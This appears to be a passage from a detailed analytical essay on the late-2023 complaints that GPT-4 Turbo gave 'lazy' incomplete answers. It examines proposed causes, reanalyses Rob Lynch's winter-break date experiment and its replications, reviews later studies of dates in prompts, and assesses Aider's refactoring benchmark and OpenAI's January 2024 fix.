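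The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* mentions a more specific hypothesis, distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one. On some coding benchmarks, GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer problems than GPT-4 and often needed a second attempt. Under this hypothesis, GPT-4 had stored some of these tasks from its training data, and the distilled model had lost them. Cost mattered to OpenAI, as Altman told the DevDay audience that the company had "decided to prioritize cost first" and would work on speed next. But there are other ways to make a model cheaper, and none of this shows that OpenAI used distillation.

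Distillation would also explain the benchmark scores better than the laziness. A model that has lost part of its ability should try tasks and fail, but users complained that the model didn't try, and Matsakis noted that rephrasing the request was sometimes enough to get the task done. A distilled model could still be lazy if its training had also favoured short answers, but the laziness would then come from that training rather than from the distillation.

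### Causes around the model

Mollick suspected that the trouble was temporary and came from an overloaded system or an unannounced change in ChatGPT's instructions. OpenAI had an opportunity to change the instructions on 6 November, when it combined ChatGPT's tools in a single mode. Matsakis passed on a tip from the newsletter The Neuron to use ChatGPT Classic, which the article describes as the original GPT-4 without later updates. Even if Classic did better, that would not show that the system prompt was the cause, because by that description Classic also ran an older model. Developers could have tested the prompt more directly by sending the snapshot the same requests with and without the system prompt that users had copied out of ChatGPT.

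The user who opened *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy* claimed that answers had not exceeded about 850 tokens since DevDay. Such a cap would cut the earlier 60-row table off after 21 rows, rather than produce one row and a suggestion that the user fill in the rest. The user's explanation was that OpenAI had trained the model to wrap up within the cap, which makes the theory mostly about post-training. The user called the theory "entirely speculation", and one reply called it nonsense. It is easy to test, because a single answer much longer than the cap would refute it. Another participant suspected that OpenAI had halved the limit from 8,192 tokens to 4,096, but a one-row CSV file is far shorter than either limit.

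The cap was only part of that user's theory about the serving system. They also supposed that OpenAI handled requests in large batches, each running for a fixed number of steps, to save time moving data between processors. Some users cited by Digital Trends blamed the load of running GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo side by side. In mid-November OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers because, Altman said, demand had "exceeded our capacity". But an overloaded system normally gives slow answers or none. For the load to make answers lazy, OpenAI would have had to respond to it in some other way, such as sending requests to a smaller model.

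A later fault shows that the serving system can change what a model writes. On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began producing word sequences that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces this to inference kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, which gave wrong results on certain configurations of graphics processors. A numerical error would be unlikely to produce the lazy answers, which kept their grammar and code intact and left out only the tedious parts. But as the rounding example showed, a serving fault could still have made lazy answers somewhat more common when a full answer and a template were already almost equally likely.

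BestHub's *GPT‑4 “Lazy” Behavior* reports that Ma Shaoping, a professor at Tsinghua University, linked the problem to temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its words, and to a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of a model process each token. These could explain why the same request gets a full answer one time and a template the next. They don't explain why templates would have become more common in November, unless OpenAI changed the temperature or the design then.

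### Saving money

Griffin reported that users suspected OpenAI of shortening answers on purpose to make ChatGPT more efficient. In the forum thread *Incomplete Code Responses from ChatGPT-4*, one of them predicted that the company would close any complaint as "operating as designed". OpenAI did have a motive. Matsakis cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run in February 2023, before GPT-4 came out, and pointed out that shorter answers would save money and relieve the strain on OpenAI's systems. There was also a precedent, since OpenAI had updated the free version's model "in order to serve more users", according to its release notes for that same month.

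Matsakis found no evidence that the laziness was a deliberate strategy, and Ars Technica reported that OpenAI denied it. A company's denial of an embarrassing motive is not strong evidence by itself, but the API complaints are stronger evidence against a deliberate strategy. The programmer in *GPT-4 turbo API is lazy by default?* could see why OpenAI might ration output to ChatGPT subscribers, but not to customers who pay for every token. OpenAI earns less from these customers when the model writes less. At the API price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, a complete 2,400-token table brings in about 7 cents in output charges, while a 100-token template brings in 0.3 cents.

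This argument has a gap, because if ChatGPT and the API ran on the same weights, and OpenAI had trained them for brevity to cut ChatGPT's costs, API customers would have got the short answers too. The saving in ChatGPT would also be smaller than it looks, since a subscriber who asks three more times before getting the full table costs OpenAI more than one who gets it at once. It seems unlikely that OpenAI deliberately made the model leave work undone. OpenAI may have decided to make it cheaper or more concise without foreseeing the laziness, which would fit everything the company wrote, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

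### Changes in the users

Someone who replied to the statement of 8 December asked whether users' expectations were rising or whether people were trying a wider range of tasks. The new model accepted longer input and ChatGPT had combined its tools, so users had reasons to try bigger jobs, which get more lazy answers even from an unchanged model. Mollick's repeat of his own July requests is weak evidence that this wasn't the full explanation. OpenAI could have used its own logs to compare the length and type of requests in October and late November.

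Selective noticing, which Welinder had suggested in July, implies that the model had not changed. It must have played some part once "lazy" had become a popular complaint, but OpenAI did not mention it in its December posts. By then an employee had written that the company was working on a laziness issue, which would have been hard to reconcile with the suggestion that users were imagining it.

### How the press misread the posts

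The Daily Beast's *OpenAI to Investigate Users’ Claims That ChatGPT Is Getting ‘Lazier’* quoted OpenAI's first two posts accurately. Many other reports contained errors, and two reversed the central claim.

OpenAI said it had not updated ChatGPT since 11 November to show that it had made no recent change that could account for the complaints. Blake, in TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT has been getting ‘lazier’*, instead reported that OpenAI had given the lack of updates as the reason ChatGPT had become lazier. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT getting 'lazier', working on a fix* gives the same explanation, but a model does not deteriorate because it goes without updates. Both also took "isn't intentional" to refer to the missing update, as if OpenAI had forgotten it. Blake quoted the follow-up post in which OpenAI tried to clear this up, but did not correct the mistake earlier in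 the article.

Dataconomy's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT got lazier* (2023) makes nearly the opposite error, reporting that OpenAI had acknowledged a possible link between the laziness and the update of 11 November. OpenAI had not acknowledged this link, though it is a sensible hypothesis. The article also claims that only ChatGPT was affected, which the API complaints contradict, and that OpenAI suggested Google's Gemini to dissatisfied users. MSPoweruser had also recommended Gemini, but as its own advice.

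Other errors were smaller and harder to spot. Search Engine Roundtable concluded that OpenAI had made no recent changes to "ChatGPT or GPT-4" that would make it lazier, although the company had mentioned only "the model". Including ChatGPT would rule out a new system prompt or new tools, and OpenAI had not ruled those out. The Decoder wrote that GPT-4 Turbo had not been updated, where OpenAI had written "GPT4". OpenAI probably did mean GPT-4 Turbo, but the change in wording hides the question of which version ChatGPT was running. Jeffrey wrote that Depue had confirmed seeing laziness "in the lab", but the post he quotes does not mention a lab.

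Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Fortune), attributed the December posts to Altman personally, but they came from the ChatGPT account, which doesn't name the person writing. Altman did post about laziness under his own name in February 2024, which may have caused the confusion. The mistake matters because "Model behavior can be unpredictable" carries more weight as the chief executive's considered view of his company's technology than as a line from a product account that ended with a saluting emoji.

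## December 2023: testing whether the model wrote less when told it was December

Even if OpenAI had not updated the model since 11 November, the date in ChatGPT's system prompt still changed every day. If the model wrote less when the prompt gave a December date, it could have become lazier with the same weights, tools and instructions. This idea became known as the winter-break hypothesis. Anyone with API access could test it by putting a false date in the system prompt.

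### How a date could make a model write less

An early version of the seasonal explanation appears in a reply to OpenAI's post of 8 December. The person wondered whether language models get "seasonal depression", since a model that imitates people and knows the date might be less useful during winter in the northern hemisphere, where about 90% of people live. As an alternative, the same person suggested that people find complex systems hard to evaluate. Science Times (2023) reports that another user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year.

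Either version can be true only if text written in December is less complete than text from other months. The training data also has to contain enough dates, such as timestamps on forum posts, for the model to associate December with less complete text. That association has to survive post-training. Finally, the model's input has to include a date when it answers a user, and that date has to affect how much it writes.

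ChatGPT did receive the date, and it could plausibly have imitated how people write in December. Zaharia, one of the researchers behind the summer study of GPT-4, explained to CIO Dive why telling a model to answer as an expert can help. The web contains text about physics by professors and by schoolchildren, and the instruction steers the model towards the professors' writing. A month might have a similar but weaker effect. Zaharia found the idea "a little surprising" but thought it possible that the training text from December was less detailed than the text from May.

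The hypothesis depends on people writing posts and code in December that stop halfway, and nobody in these exchanges measured whether they do. People who take time off in December mostly write fewer posts and less code, but that doesn't mean what they do write is incomplete.

If winter is the cause, the laziness should be about as bad in January and February as in December, but if the holidays are the cause, it should end early in January without a fix. Neither version explains laziness in the API unless the developer's prompt included a date or OpenAI added one.

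### Lynch's test

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, posted the best-known test on 11 December. As Willison quotes the post, Lynch repeatedly sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request to implement a machine-learning task in code without libraries, with the date in the system prompt set to either May or December. He collected 477 completions for each month, which averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December (t-test, p < 2.28e-07). According to thegeek.games, he invited others to reproduce the result by changing only the date in the system message, and Mollick responded that the hypothesis might actually be true.

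A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the gap that chance would usually produce. Lynch did not give the standard deviation, which describes how much individual answers varied, but it can be worked out from his other figures. The calculations here are not his, and they assume that his p-value is two-sided, meaning that it counts gaps in either direction. Such a p-value corresponds to a gap of about 5.18 standard errors, so:

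standard error = 212 / 5.18 ≈ 41 characters

standard deviation ≈ 41 × √(477 / 2) ≈ 630 characters

standardised effect ≈ 212 / 630 ≈ 0.34

The December answers were 4.9% shorter on average than the May answers, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, so the two sets of lengths overlapped heavily. If the lengths were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen December answer would be shorter than a randomly chosen May answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month made no difference.

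Zaharia told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". It was small, but chance is a poor explanation for Lynch's figures, since it would produce a gap this large only about once in four million tests. If he reported the numbers correctly and the answers were independent of one another, something made his two sets of answers differ, though not necessarily the season.

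### The attempts to reproduce it

Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a smaller repeat of Lynch's test by an unnamed user. The user ran 80 completions for each month in ChainForge, a graphical tool for testing prompts, and found no significant difference (p ≈ 0.089). On 12 December the AI researcher Ian Arawjo posted that he "still" could not reproduce Lynch's result at N=240. "Still" implies an earlier attempt, which was probably the run of 80.

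Arawjo did not specify whether the 240 completions were for each month or for both together. Each month seems more likely, because Lynch's figure and the figure of 80 are both per month. The sample size affects how much weight the failure to replicate should carry. The table gives the chance that a repeat would find a significant difference at the 5% level if the true gap was the one Lynch measured, and if it was 132 characters, roughly the smallest gap reasonably consistent with his data.

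| Completions per month | True gap of 212 characters | True gap of 132 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56% | 26% |
| 120 | 74% | 37% |
| 240 | 95% | 63% |

With 80 completions, a failure to replicate the effect means very little. If the answers varied as much as Lynch's, a p-value of 0.089 would correspond to a gap of about 170 characters, which is close to what he found if December was again the shorter month. The run with 240 completions is much more informative. If N was per month, a failure was about 20 times as likely with no effect as with an effect of 212 characters. It was only about two and a half times as likely with no effect as with an effect of 132 characters, so the run could have missed an effect that small.

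Press reports conflicted on whether Lynch's results had been reproduced. Jeffrey wrote that others had "independently reproduced" them but did not name anyone. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing them, and Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven". Arawjo's failed attempt is the only sizable replication reported with both a name and figures.

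Arawjo also objected to Lynch's method. Arawjo ran a Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data follow a normal distribution, and found that the answer lengths did not. He concluded that a t-test was not a valid way to compare the averages.

This objection is weak at Lynch's sample size. A t-test needs the averages to be roughly normal, and averages of hundreds of independent answers nearly always are, even when the individual answers are not. A few enormous values could change that, but the limit of 4,096 tokens prevents them. Any lopsidedness in the lengths also tends to cancel, because the test subtracts one average from the other and both are based on the same number of answers. With a few hundred answers, a Shapiro–Wilk test can detect departures from normality that are far too small to matter.

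Non-normal data could still distort a p-value as extreme as Lynch's. But even if the true value were a thousand times larger, about 0.0002, the result would still be significant. Lynch could have avoided the issue by shuffling the month labels thousands of times and counting how often a gap of at least 212 characters appeared.

Arawjo's failed repeat is therefore better evidence than his objection. Neither supports his conclusion that ChatGPT has no "seasonal affective disorder", because failing to find an effect with one set of requests doesn't rule one out.

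### What a 5% gap could explain

Even if Lynch's result is real, it explains little of what users complained about. A 5% cut would shorten the 60-row table mentioned earlier to 57 rows, but the Reddit user got only one row.

The average could conceal something more serious. Suppose that a full answer has 4,298 characters and a template 1,000. If 6.4% of the December answers were templates and none of the May answers were, the December average would fall by the same 212 characters:

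0.064 × (4,298 − 1,000) ≈ 212

The two averages don't show whether this happened or every answer became slightly shorter, though the individual lengths could. Even an increase of six percentage points would be hard for one person to notice, for the reasons given in the first section.

Length is also a poor measure of completeness. A program can be shorter because it has fewer comments or tidier code, and an answer with placeholders can be long because it includes a long explanation. Lynch counted characters and did not report whether the code was finished or ran. According to Science Times, all 954 completions also answered the same type of prompt, so the result might not hold for a different programming task, let alone a CSV file.

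The timing is a further problem, because the complaints began in November. The Reddit user posted about the CSV file on the 24th, when ChatGPT's system prompt would have given a November date. Jeffrey's account of the hypothesis includes late November in the holiday season, but Lynch compared only May and December, and a difference between those two months doesn't show whether the model would also write less in November. Users had also called GPT-4 lazy in June, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

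Lynch's test does provide evidence about another proposed cause, a cap on answer length. A forum user had claimed that answers no longer exceeded about 850 tokens. Ximalaya Technology Team put the cost of Lynch's test at about $28, which at $0.03 per 1,000 output tokens would pay for roughly 930,000 tokens, or 980 per answer. An average above 850 rules out such a cap in the API and makes it unlikely that OpenAI had trained the weights shared by the API and ChatGPT to stop there, but ChatGPT could still have had its own cap.

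### Later experiments on dates in prompts

Two larger studies have since found that the date in a prompt affects a model's answers, but mostly in ways unrelated to the season.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They changed only the date and made each model always output its most likely next token, so that repeating a request with the same date reproduced the answer exactly. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong. The switches mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by only about two percentage points. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of the questions.

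The wording changed much more often than the score. In five of the six models, more than two thirds of the answers differed in some way between two dates. Their length changed by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model, with some answers getting longer and others shorter.

Lynch's 5% gap might therefore be what any two dates would produce on his request. Across hundreds of different requests, the longer and shorter answers would largely balance out, but Lynch used only one. He could have checked by comparing two dates in May. If those answers also differed by 200 characters, the season would not explain the gap.

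The comparison with Lynch's test is only suggestive. He averaged hundreds of randomly sampled answers, and those averages should change less than the single most likely answer. The models were also smaller than GPT-4 Turbo probably was, and came from other training runs. But an arbitrary effect of this kind would explain how Lynch could find a real difference and Arawjo could miss it, if Arawjo's requests or dates were even slightly different.

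Some of the findings look more favourable to the winter-break hypothesis. In one of the six models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, January dates changed the output five times as much as a typical date did. But Zahran and colleagues measured how much the output changed, not whether it became less complete. For two other models, the year mattered more than the month.

They also found that when the same Llama model was told it was 1963, its replies often disputed the date or declined to answer. The likely reason is a conflict with the model's prompt, which gives its knowledge cutoff as December 2023. Such refusals accounted for most of the answers that went from right to wrong. In a test of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, no date between 2024 and 2026 significantly increased any model's refusals. That test is only indirect evidence about tedious tasks.

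In *Dating the Model* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues came closer to testing for a seasonal effect by running nine models on standard benchmarks with every date in 2024. On the coding benchmark, scores for the best and worst dates differed by up to 7.3 percentage points, or 12 of the 164 problems. Those are the two most extreme days of the year, so the gap between two ordinary days would be much smaller.

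Accuracy on multiple-choice questions showed no trend over the year. The median correlation between date and accuracy, across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, was 0.02. If a model's 31 worst days had all fallen in December, the correlation would have been about −0.23, so most of the models had no dip that severe, although a mild one could go unnoticed. A dip from December to February would be harder to detect with this measure because it would affect both ends of the year.

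Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also checked whether different models did worse on the same dates, as they should have if all had learned the same seasonal pattern from human writing. Any given date shifted two models' results in the same direction only 51% of the time, almost exactly chance. The researchers concluded that the date acts as noise specific to each model and dataset. For one model, rewording the system prompt in six ways changed accuracy about as much as changing the date did.

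This is fairly strong evidence against a common winter effect on accuracy, but not against an effect on effort, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter and a model can't leave most of the work to the user.

### The date in the prompt and the time of the request

The winter-break hypothesis is about the date a model is told. The date on which the model answers could separately affect its answer through the serving system, even if the prompt contained no date. In ChatGPT the two dates always changed together. Lynch separated them by telling the model in December that it was May.

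If Lynch sent all the May requests before the December ones, any change in the serving system between the two batches would look like an effect of the month. His post does not give the order. Arawjo's objection about normality does not address this problem. It is more serious than that objection because it would make the answers within each batch resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

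Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 3 to 9 December 2025. OpenAI's servers inserted the date even when the system prompt was empty, so the researchers could not change it and had to wait a day to test the next date. Accuracy varied by up to 4% over the week. They attributed this to the date because two runs on the same date always gave identical scores. But OpenAI could have changed something else overnight, and two runs on the same day would not reveal it. There is no evidence on whether OpenAI also inserted the date for GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. If it did, Lynch's May prompts would have contained two conflicting dates.

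*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of time itself. Tschisgale and Wulff sent a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the same question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, was about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs when connected in different ways. The model judged four statements and earned a quarter of a point for each correct judgment. Its 6,930 answers scored 0.632 on average, with no drift over the three months.

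Tschisgale and Wulff then looked for regular cycles with a Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into waves of different lengths. Six cycle lengths were statistically significant: about 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. None was exactly 24 hours. They interpreted the pattern as a daily rhythm that changes over the week. They estimate that the cycles account for about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages and can move the score by 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1.

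They suggested that demand might be the cause. When many people are using the service, a provider might send some requests to a compressed model or take other shortcuts that lower the quality of the answers. They acknowledged that they had not established this, and their experiment used only one question. They proposed repeating it on a model running on private hardware, where no other users compete for capacity.

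Their evidence that the cycles exist is weaker than it appears from the 20% figure. They tested about 87 wave lengths, each with a 5% chance of passing by accident. About four should therefore have passed even if the model's performance never changed, and the six that did pass are not many more.

The size of the variation raises the same doubt. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so chance alone should give averages of ten a standard deviation of

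0.260 / √10 ≈ 0.082.

The power of the six waves and their 20% share of the variation imply that the actual averages had a standard deviation of about 0.083. If real cycles had produced a fifth of the variation, the standard deviation should have been about 0.091, so nearly all of the variation looks like ordinary sampling noise. The snapshot may still have performed better at some hours than others, but the differences were probably much smaller than the published figures.

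If the published figures were right, two batches sent at different times of day could differ by as much as Lynch's two months did. The swing of 0.139 is about half the standard deviation of a single answer, while his two months differed by a third of a standard deviation. The data cover only August to October, so they can't show whether a model does worse in winter.

### A test that would settle it

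A better experiment would start with about 50 of the tasks that users complained about, such as filling in tables, converting files and writing long programs. It would score each answer for completeness, for example by the share of requested rows the model filled in or requested functions it wrote without placeholders. The scorers should not know which month the prompt contained.

The prompts would cover all twelve months, with several days in each month so that the effect of one unusual date isn't mistaken for a seasonal pattern. They would also cover several years, to separate the effect of the month from the effect of time since GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge cutoff in April 2023. If Lynch's May was May 2023, it came one month after that cutoff and his December came eight months after it, so the model may have responded to the longer gap rather than the month. Some prompts should contain no date,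 to test whether the laziness occurs without one.

The requests should go out in random order, so that busy periods and changes in the serving system affect prompts for every month equally. Running the whole experiment once in May and again in December would separate the effect of the date in the prompt from that of the actual date. Under the winter-break hypothesis, prompts that mention December should get less complete answers in both runs. If the serving system is responsible, all the answers should be worse in one run, whatever month the prompts mention.

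Telling a 10% rate of lazy answers from a 5% rate would take 435 answers per month, or 5,220 for all twelve months. At the price of Lynch's test, that would have cost about $150 in December 2023, though the longer tasks would have raised the cost somewhat. Outsiders could still run the experiment on current models, but only OpenAI could now run it on gpt-4-1106-preview.

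## December 2023 to April 2024: measuring unfinished code and testing the announced fixes

The winter-break tests measured the length of answers. On 21 December 2023, Paul Gauthier published a test that came closer to measuring how complete they were. Gauthier develops Aider, a program that lets a language model edit the files of a software project, and he wanted GPT-4 Turbo to stop leaving placeholder comments in them. In his test, the model has to move a piece of code, and a script checks how much of it reaches the new location. OpenAI released two more versions of GPT-4 Turbo by April 2024, the first expressly to reduce laziness, and Gauthier ran the same test on both.

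### How the benchmark detects missing code

The few lazy answers on Aider's 133 small exercises had come during refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does, so Gauthier looked for refactoring tasks in large files. He wrote a script that searched nine popular open-source Python projects for suitable methods (functions that belong to a larger unit of code called a class). A method qualified if it was long, its class contained at least twice as much code as the method, and it did not use "self", the parameter that connects a method to the rest of its class. A method that does not use "self" can be moved out of its class without rewriting. The script found 89 suitable files.

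The script measured length in nodes of a syntax tree. Python builds this tree from a program's text, with a node for each element, such as a variable, a number or a function call. The chosen methods had at least 100 to 250 nodes. Comments don't appear in the tree, so replacing 150 nodes of code with a comment of any length lowers the count by 150.

One task uses a file from the web framework Django. The class CsrfViewMiddleware contains a method, _set_csrf_cookie, that sets a security cookie. The model has to turn the method into a standalone function with the same name and update any calls to it, which is essentially cutting and pasting. Suppose the method has 150 nodes and the whole class has 700. A complete answer leaves a standalone function of about 150 nodes and a class of about 550. If the model writes only the first line of the function and a comment such as "include original method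 body", the new function has just a few nodes.

Gauthier's script makes four checks. The new file must be valid Python, the function must exist outside the class, the function must have about as many nodes as the original method, and the class must remain but be smaller by about the same amount. The placeholder fails the third check. It may well fail the first too, because Python doesn't accept a function whose body contains only a comment.

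Gauthier called this "not a rigorous test" of whether the refactoring was correct. The script never runs the code, and its checks don't cover the calls that the model was supposed to update. The task's simplicity does help in measuring omitted work, though. The request already contains all the code that the model has to write, and a method of this size is normally a few hundred tokens long, far below the output limit of 4,096. Difficulty or lack of room is therefore unlikely to explain why the model left code out.

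### Changing the output format

Aider prompts the model for edits and applies them to the file. In its older format, SEARCH/REPLACE, the model quotes the existing lines and then writes their replacements. Gauthier compared this with unified diffs, which programmers' tools commonly use to display changes. A diff has a minus sign before each deleted line, a plus sign before each new one and a space before each unchanged one. Diffs normally include line numbers too, but GPT-4 was so bad at these that Aider told it to leave them out and treated each diff as a search and replace, so the two formats convey the same edits in different notation.

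| | SEARCH/REPLACE | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 of June 2023, tasks passed | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, tasks passed | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, tasks with placeholder comments | 12 of 89 | 4 of 89 |

Gauthier suggested that a diff makes the model more rigorous because it writes as if for a program rather than a person. This is plausible, since people who show each other code often write "rest of the function here", whereas a diff containing that line would damage the file. But he did not test the explanation, and he changed more than the notation. He told the model to write new versions of whole functions instead of altering scattered lines, and without that instruction editing errors rose by 30% to 50%. Aider also tolerated many small mistakes in the diffs, and when Gauthier switched this tolerance off in a test on the small exercises, editing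 errors went up ninefold.

The claim in the article's title, that diffs make GPT-4 Turbo three times less lazy, is based on the fall from 12 tasks to 4. These counts are so small that the strength of the evidence depends on whether the 4 were among the original 12, which the article doesn't report. If they all were, chance would produce a change this one-sided less than 1% of the time, and if none were, about 8% of the time. The rise in tasks passed, from about 18 to about 54, is much too large to be due to chance.

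But most of that rise had little to do with placeholders. GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 tasks with the older format and 35 with diffs, so failures fell by 36 while tasks with placeholder comments fell by 8. Even if all 12 tasks that originally had placeholders failed, the other 59 failures had none. In some of those, the model may have dropped code without leaving a comment, which the node count would catch. Many were probably editing errors. If the model omits a comment when quoting the lines it is replacing, for example, Aider can't find those lines in the file. Such errors were common even with diffs. Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, a later table of results on the same 89 tasks, reports that GPT-4 Turbo used the edit format correctly on only 39.3% of them.

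Gauthier also used the benchmark to test remedies that users were recommending to each other. He tried a prompt telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and suffered from "truncated code trauma". It lowered the scores with both formats. Since the scores count finished tasks, the prompt may have caused more editing errors rather than more laziness, and because it combined four appeals, the result doesn't show which one lowered the scores. It suggests that users who believed in these appeals had been judging from a few lucky answers. Gauthier also tried telling the model to be tireless and diligent, but this too worked far less well than using diffs.

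### What the benchmark suggests about the cause

The results count somewhat against the theory that GPT-4 Turbo had lost some of GPT-4's ability through distillation. When it used diffs, the same snapshot wrote out code that it had left out or mangled in the other format, so it was capable of most of the coding work. The results fit the post-training explanation better.

The benchmark result also makes it more plausible that ChatGPT's instructions and tools contributed to the problem. If changing the output format can cut placeholder comments by two thirds without changing the model's weights, a rewritten system prompt or new tools might increase them by a similar factor. The benchmark can't show whether OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT on 6 November had any such effect, because Aider sends its requests through the API with its own instructions.

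The June 2023 GPT-4's poor score is harder to interpret because 28% of the files were too large for its context window, the amount of text it could take in at once. It could not have scored above 72%, so the 26% it scored with SEARCH/REPLACE does not by itself show that GPT-4 Turbo's poor performance was nothing new. On the 64 or so tasks that did fit, the older model passed about 36% with SEARCH/REPLACE and 82% with diffs. Aider gives no separate figure for GPT-4 Turbo on those tasks, but even if they included all 18 of its passes with SEARCH/REPLACE, it would have scored only 28%.

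With the older format, GPT-4 Turbo did no better than the June model on files that both could read, and perhaps a good deal worse. That would fit the complaints, but the smallest possible gap, 23 tasks against 18, could easily be chance. Aider reports no placeholder count for the June model, so that model may have been nearly as lazy, or it may have finished its code and made mistakes in the edit format.

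The benchmark also does not show how common laziness was. Gauthier was trying to provoke laziness, so he built the benchmark from the kind of task on which he had already seen GPT-4 Turbo be lazy. He did not use the model's failures to select individual tasks, which would have been a worse bias. The model left placeholders in 13% of the refactoring tasks and gave lazy answers on about 2% of the small exercises. A programmer in December 2023 could have seen a rate close to either figure, depending on the size of their files.

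### The announcements of January and February 2024

OpenAI had written in December that it was looking into a fix. On 25 January 2024 it released a new snapshot, gpt-4-0125-preview, which it said completed tasks such as code generation "more thoroughly than the previous preview model" and was "intended to reduce" laziness. OpenAI did not explain why the previous model had been less thorough.

The post is more specific about nearly everything else. It says the new snapshot fixed a bug affecting text in languages other than English. It also announces embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and reports that one of them scored 44.0% on a multi-language search test, up from 31.4% for its predecessor. OpenAI gave no measurement of laziness before or after the update. "Intended to reduce" is a cautious phrase, because it would remain true even if the new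 model turned out to be just as lazy.

How OpenAI tried to fix the laziness is weak evidence about its cause. If the cause had been a fault in a serving system that all the models shared, OpenAI could have repaired it and improved the existing snapshot without releasing another. OpenAI instead released a new version, which suggests that it expected to reduce laziness by changing the model. More than 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo by then, so many developers had a reason to try the new version.

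Altman posted on 4 February that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy", after "a slow start on its new year's resolutions". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* took the slow start to mean that earlier updates had not helped immediately. That is a reasonable reading of the joke, but Altman mentioned neither an update nor a version, and he may have meant the January snapshot, a change to ChatGPT or both. Tom's Guide also reported that OpenAI had revealed in December that the model became lazy "after an update". This claim, like a similar one in Dataconomy, goes beyond what OpenAI had written.

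Altman's "slow start" is slight evidence against the holiday version of the winter-break hypothesis, but not against the winter version, because it implies that the laziness did not end by itself in early January. OpenAI had changed the model by February, so the date of any improvement can no longer distinguish the two versions.

### How the new versions scored

Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that, on the 89 tasks, the January model did better than the November one with SEARCH/REPLACE but worse with unified diffs. Both models scored higher with diffs than either did with SEARCH/REPLACE, so the November model with diffs remained the best choice for a programmer using Aider.

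That is presumably why Gauthier called the new model lazier, but his title is too strong if read as a judgment of OpenAI's claim. OpenAI had said that the new model was more thorough than the old one, not that it would do better with a format one developer had chosen because it suited the old one. The January model did improve with SEARCH/REPLACE, the format in which the November model had left the most placeholders. The most relevant comparison would have been to ask both models for code in plain conversation, as ChatGPT users did, but Aider's benchmark was not meant to test that.

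The leaderboard gives these figures for the three versions with unified diffs:

| GPT-4 Turbo version | Tasks completed | Tasks with correct edit format |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| January 2024 | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| April 2024 | 34.1% | 30.7% |

The 50.6% for the November model doesn't match the 61% that Gauthier reported in December 2023, with no explanation from Aider. The difference amounts to nine tasks, and two runs of an unchanged model could differ by that much by chance about one time in six. Changes in Aider could also be responsible, so a ten-point difference on this benchmark isn't enough to show that a model has changed.

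The January model finished 15 fewer tasks than the November model, which scored 50.6%, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 40 times. The last column shows that the January model used the edit format correctly slightly more often, so malformed edits can't easily explain why its score fell. It may well have been leaving out more code when it wrote diffs, as Gauthier supposed. A count of placeholder comments would test this. Aider's benchmark software records these comments separately from the pass rate, but neither the January article nor the leaderboard gives the count.

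OpenAI released the next version, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, in April. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) gives it 34% on the refactoring tasks and calls it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model "by a significant margin". The leaderboard doesn't support this claim, because the January model scored slightly lower, at 33.7%. With the older format, the April model scored 21.4%, about the same as the November model's original 20%.

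On the small exercises, however, the April model scored 62%, compared with 63% to 66% for the other GPT-4 models, a difference of at most five or six exercises out of 133. It did badly only where it had to write out a lot of code, whereas a model that had become worse at programming in general should have done badly on both tests. Laziness would produce this pattern, but trouble with editing large files would produce much the same one.

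In April 2024, Gauthier, an experienced developer, preferred gpt-4-1106-preview to both of its successors, even though users had complained about it. He kept it as Aider's default model and called it by far the strongest coder of the GPT-4 models.

### Why a fix need not reveal the cause

Even if the January model had passed every test and the complaints had stopped, this would not necessarily have favored any one explanation for the placeholders. OpenAI could have achieved the same result by training the model on thousands of examples of complete code. Such training would probably reduce placeholders whether they came from earlier post-training that rewarded brevity, from text written in December, or from instructions in ChatGPT's system prompt.

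Gauthier, for example, used unified diffs to cut the number of tasks with placeholders from 12 to 4. That improvement doesn't imply that the lack of unified diffs had made GPT-4 Turbo lazy in November, and he didn't learn what had.

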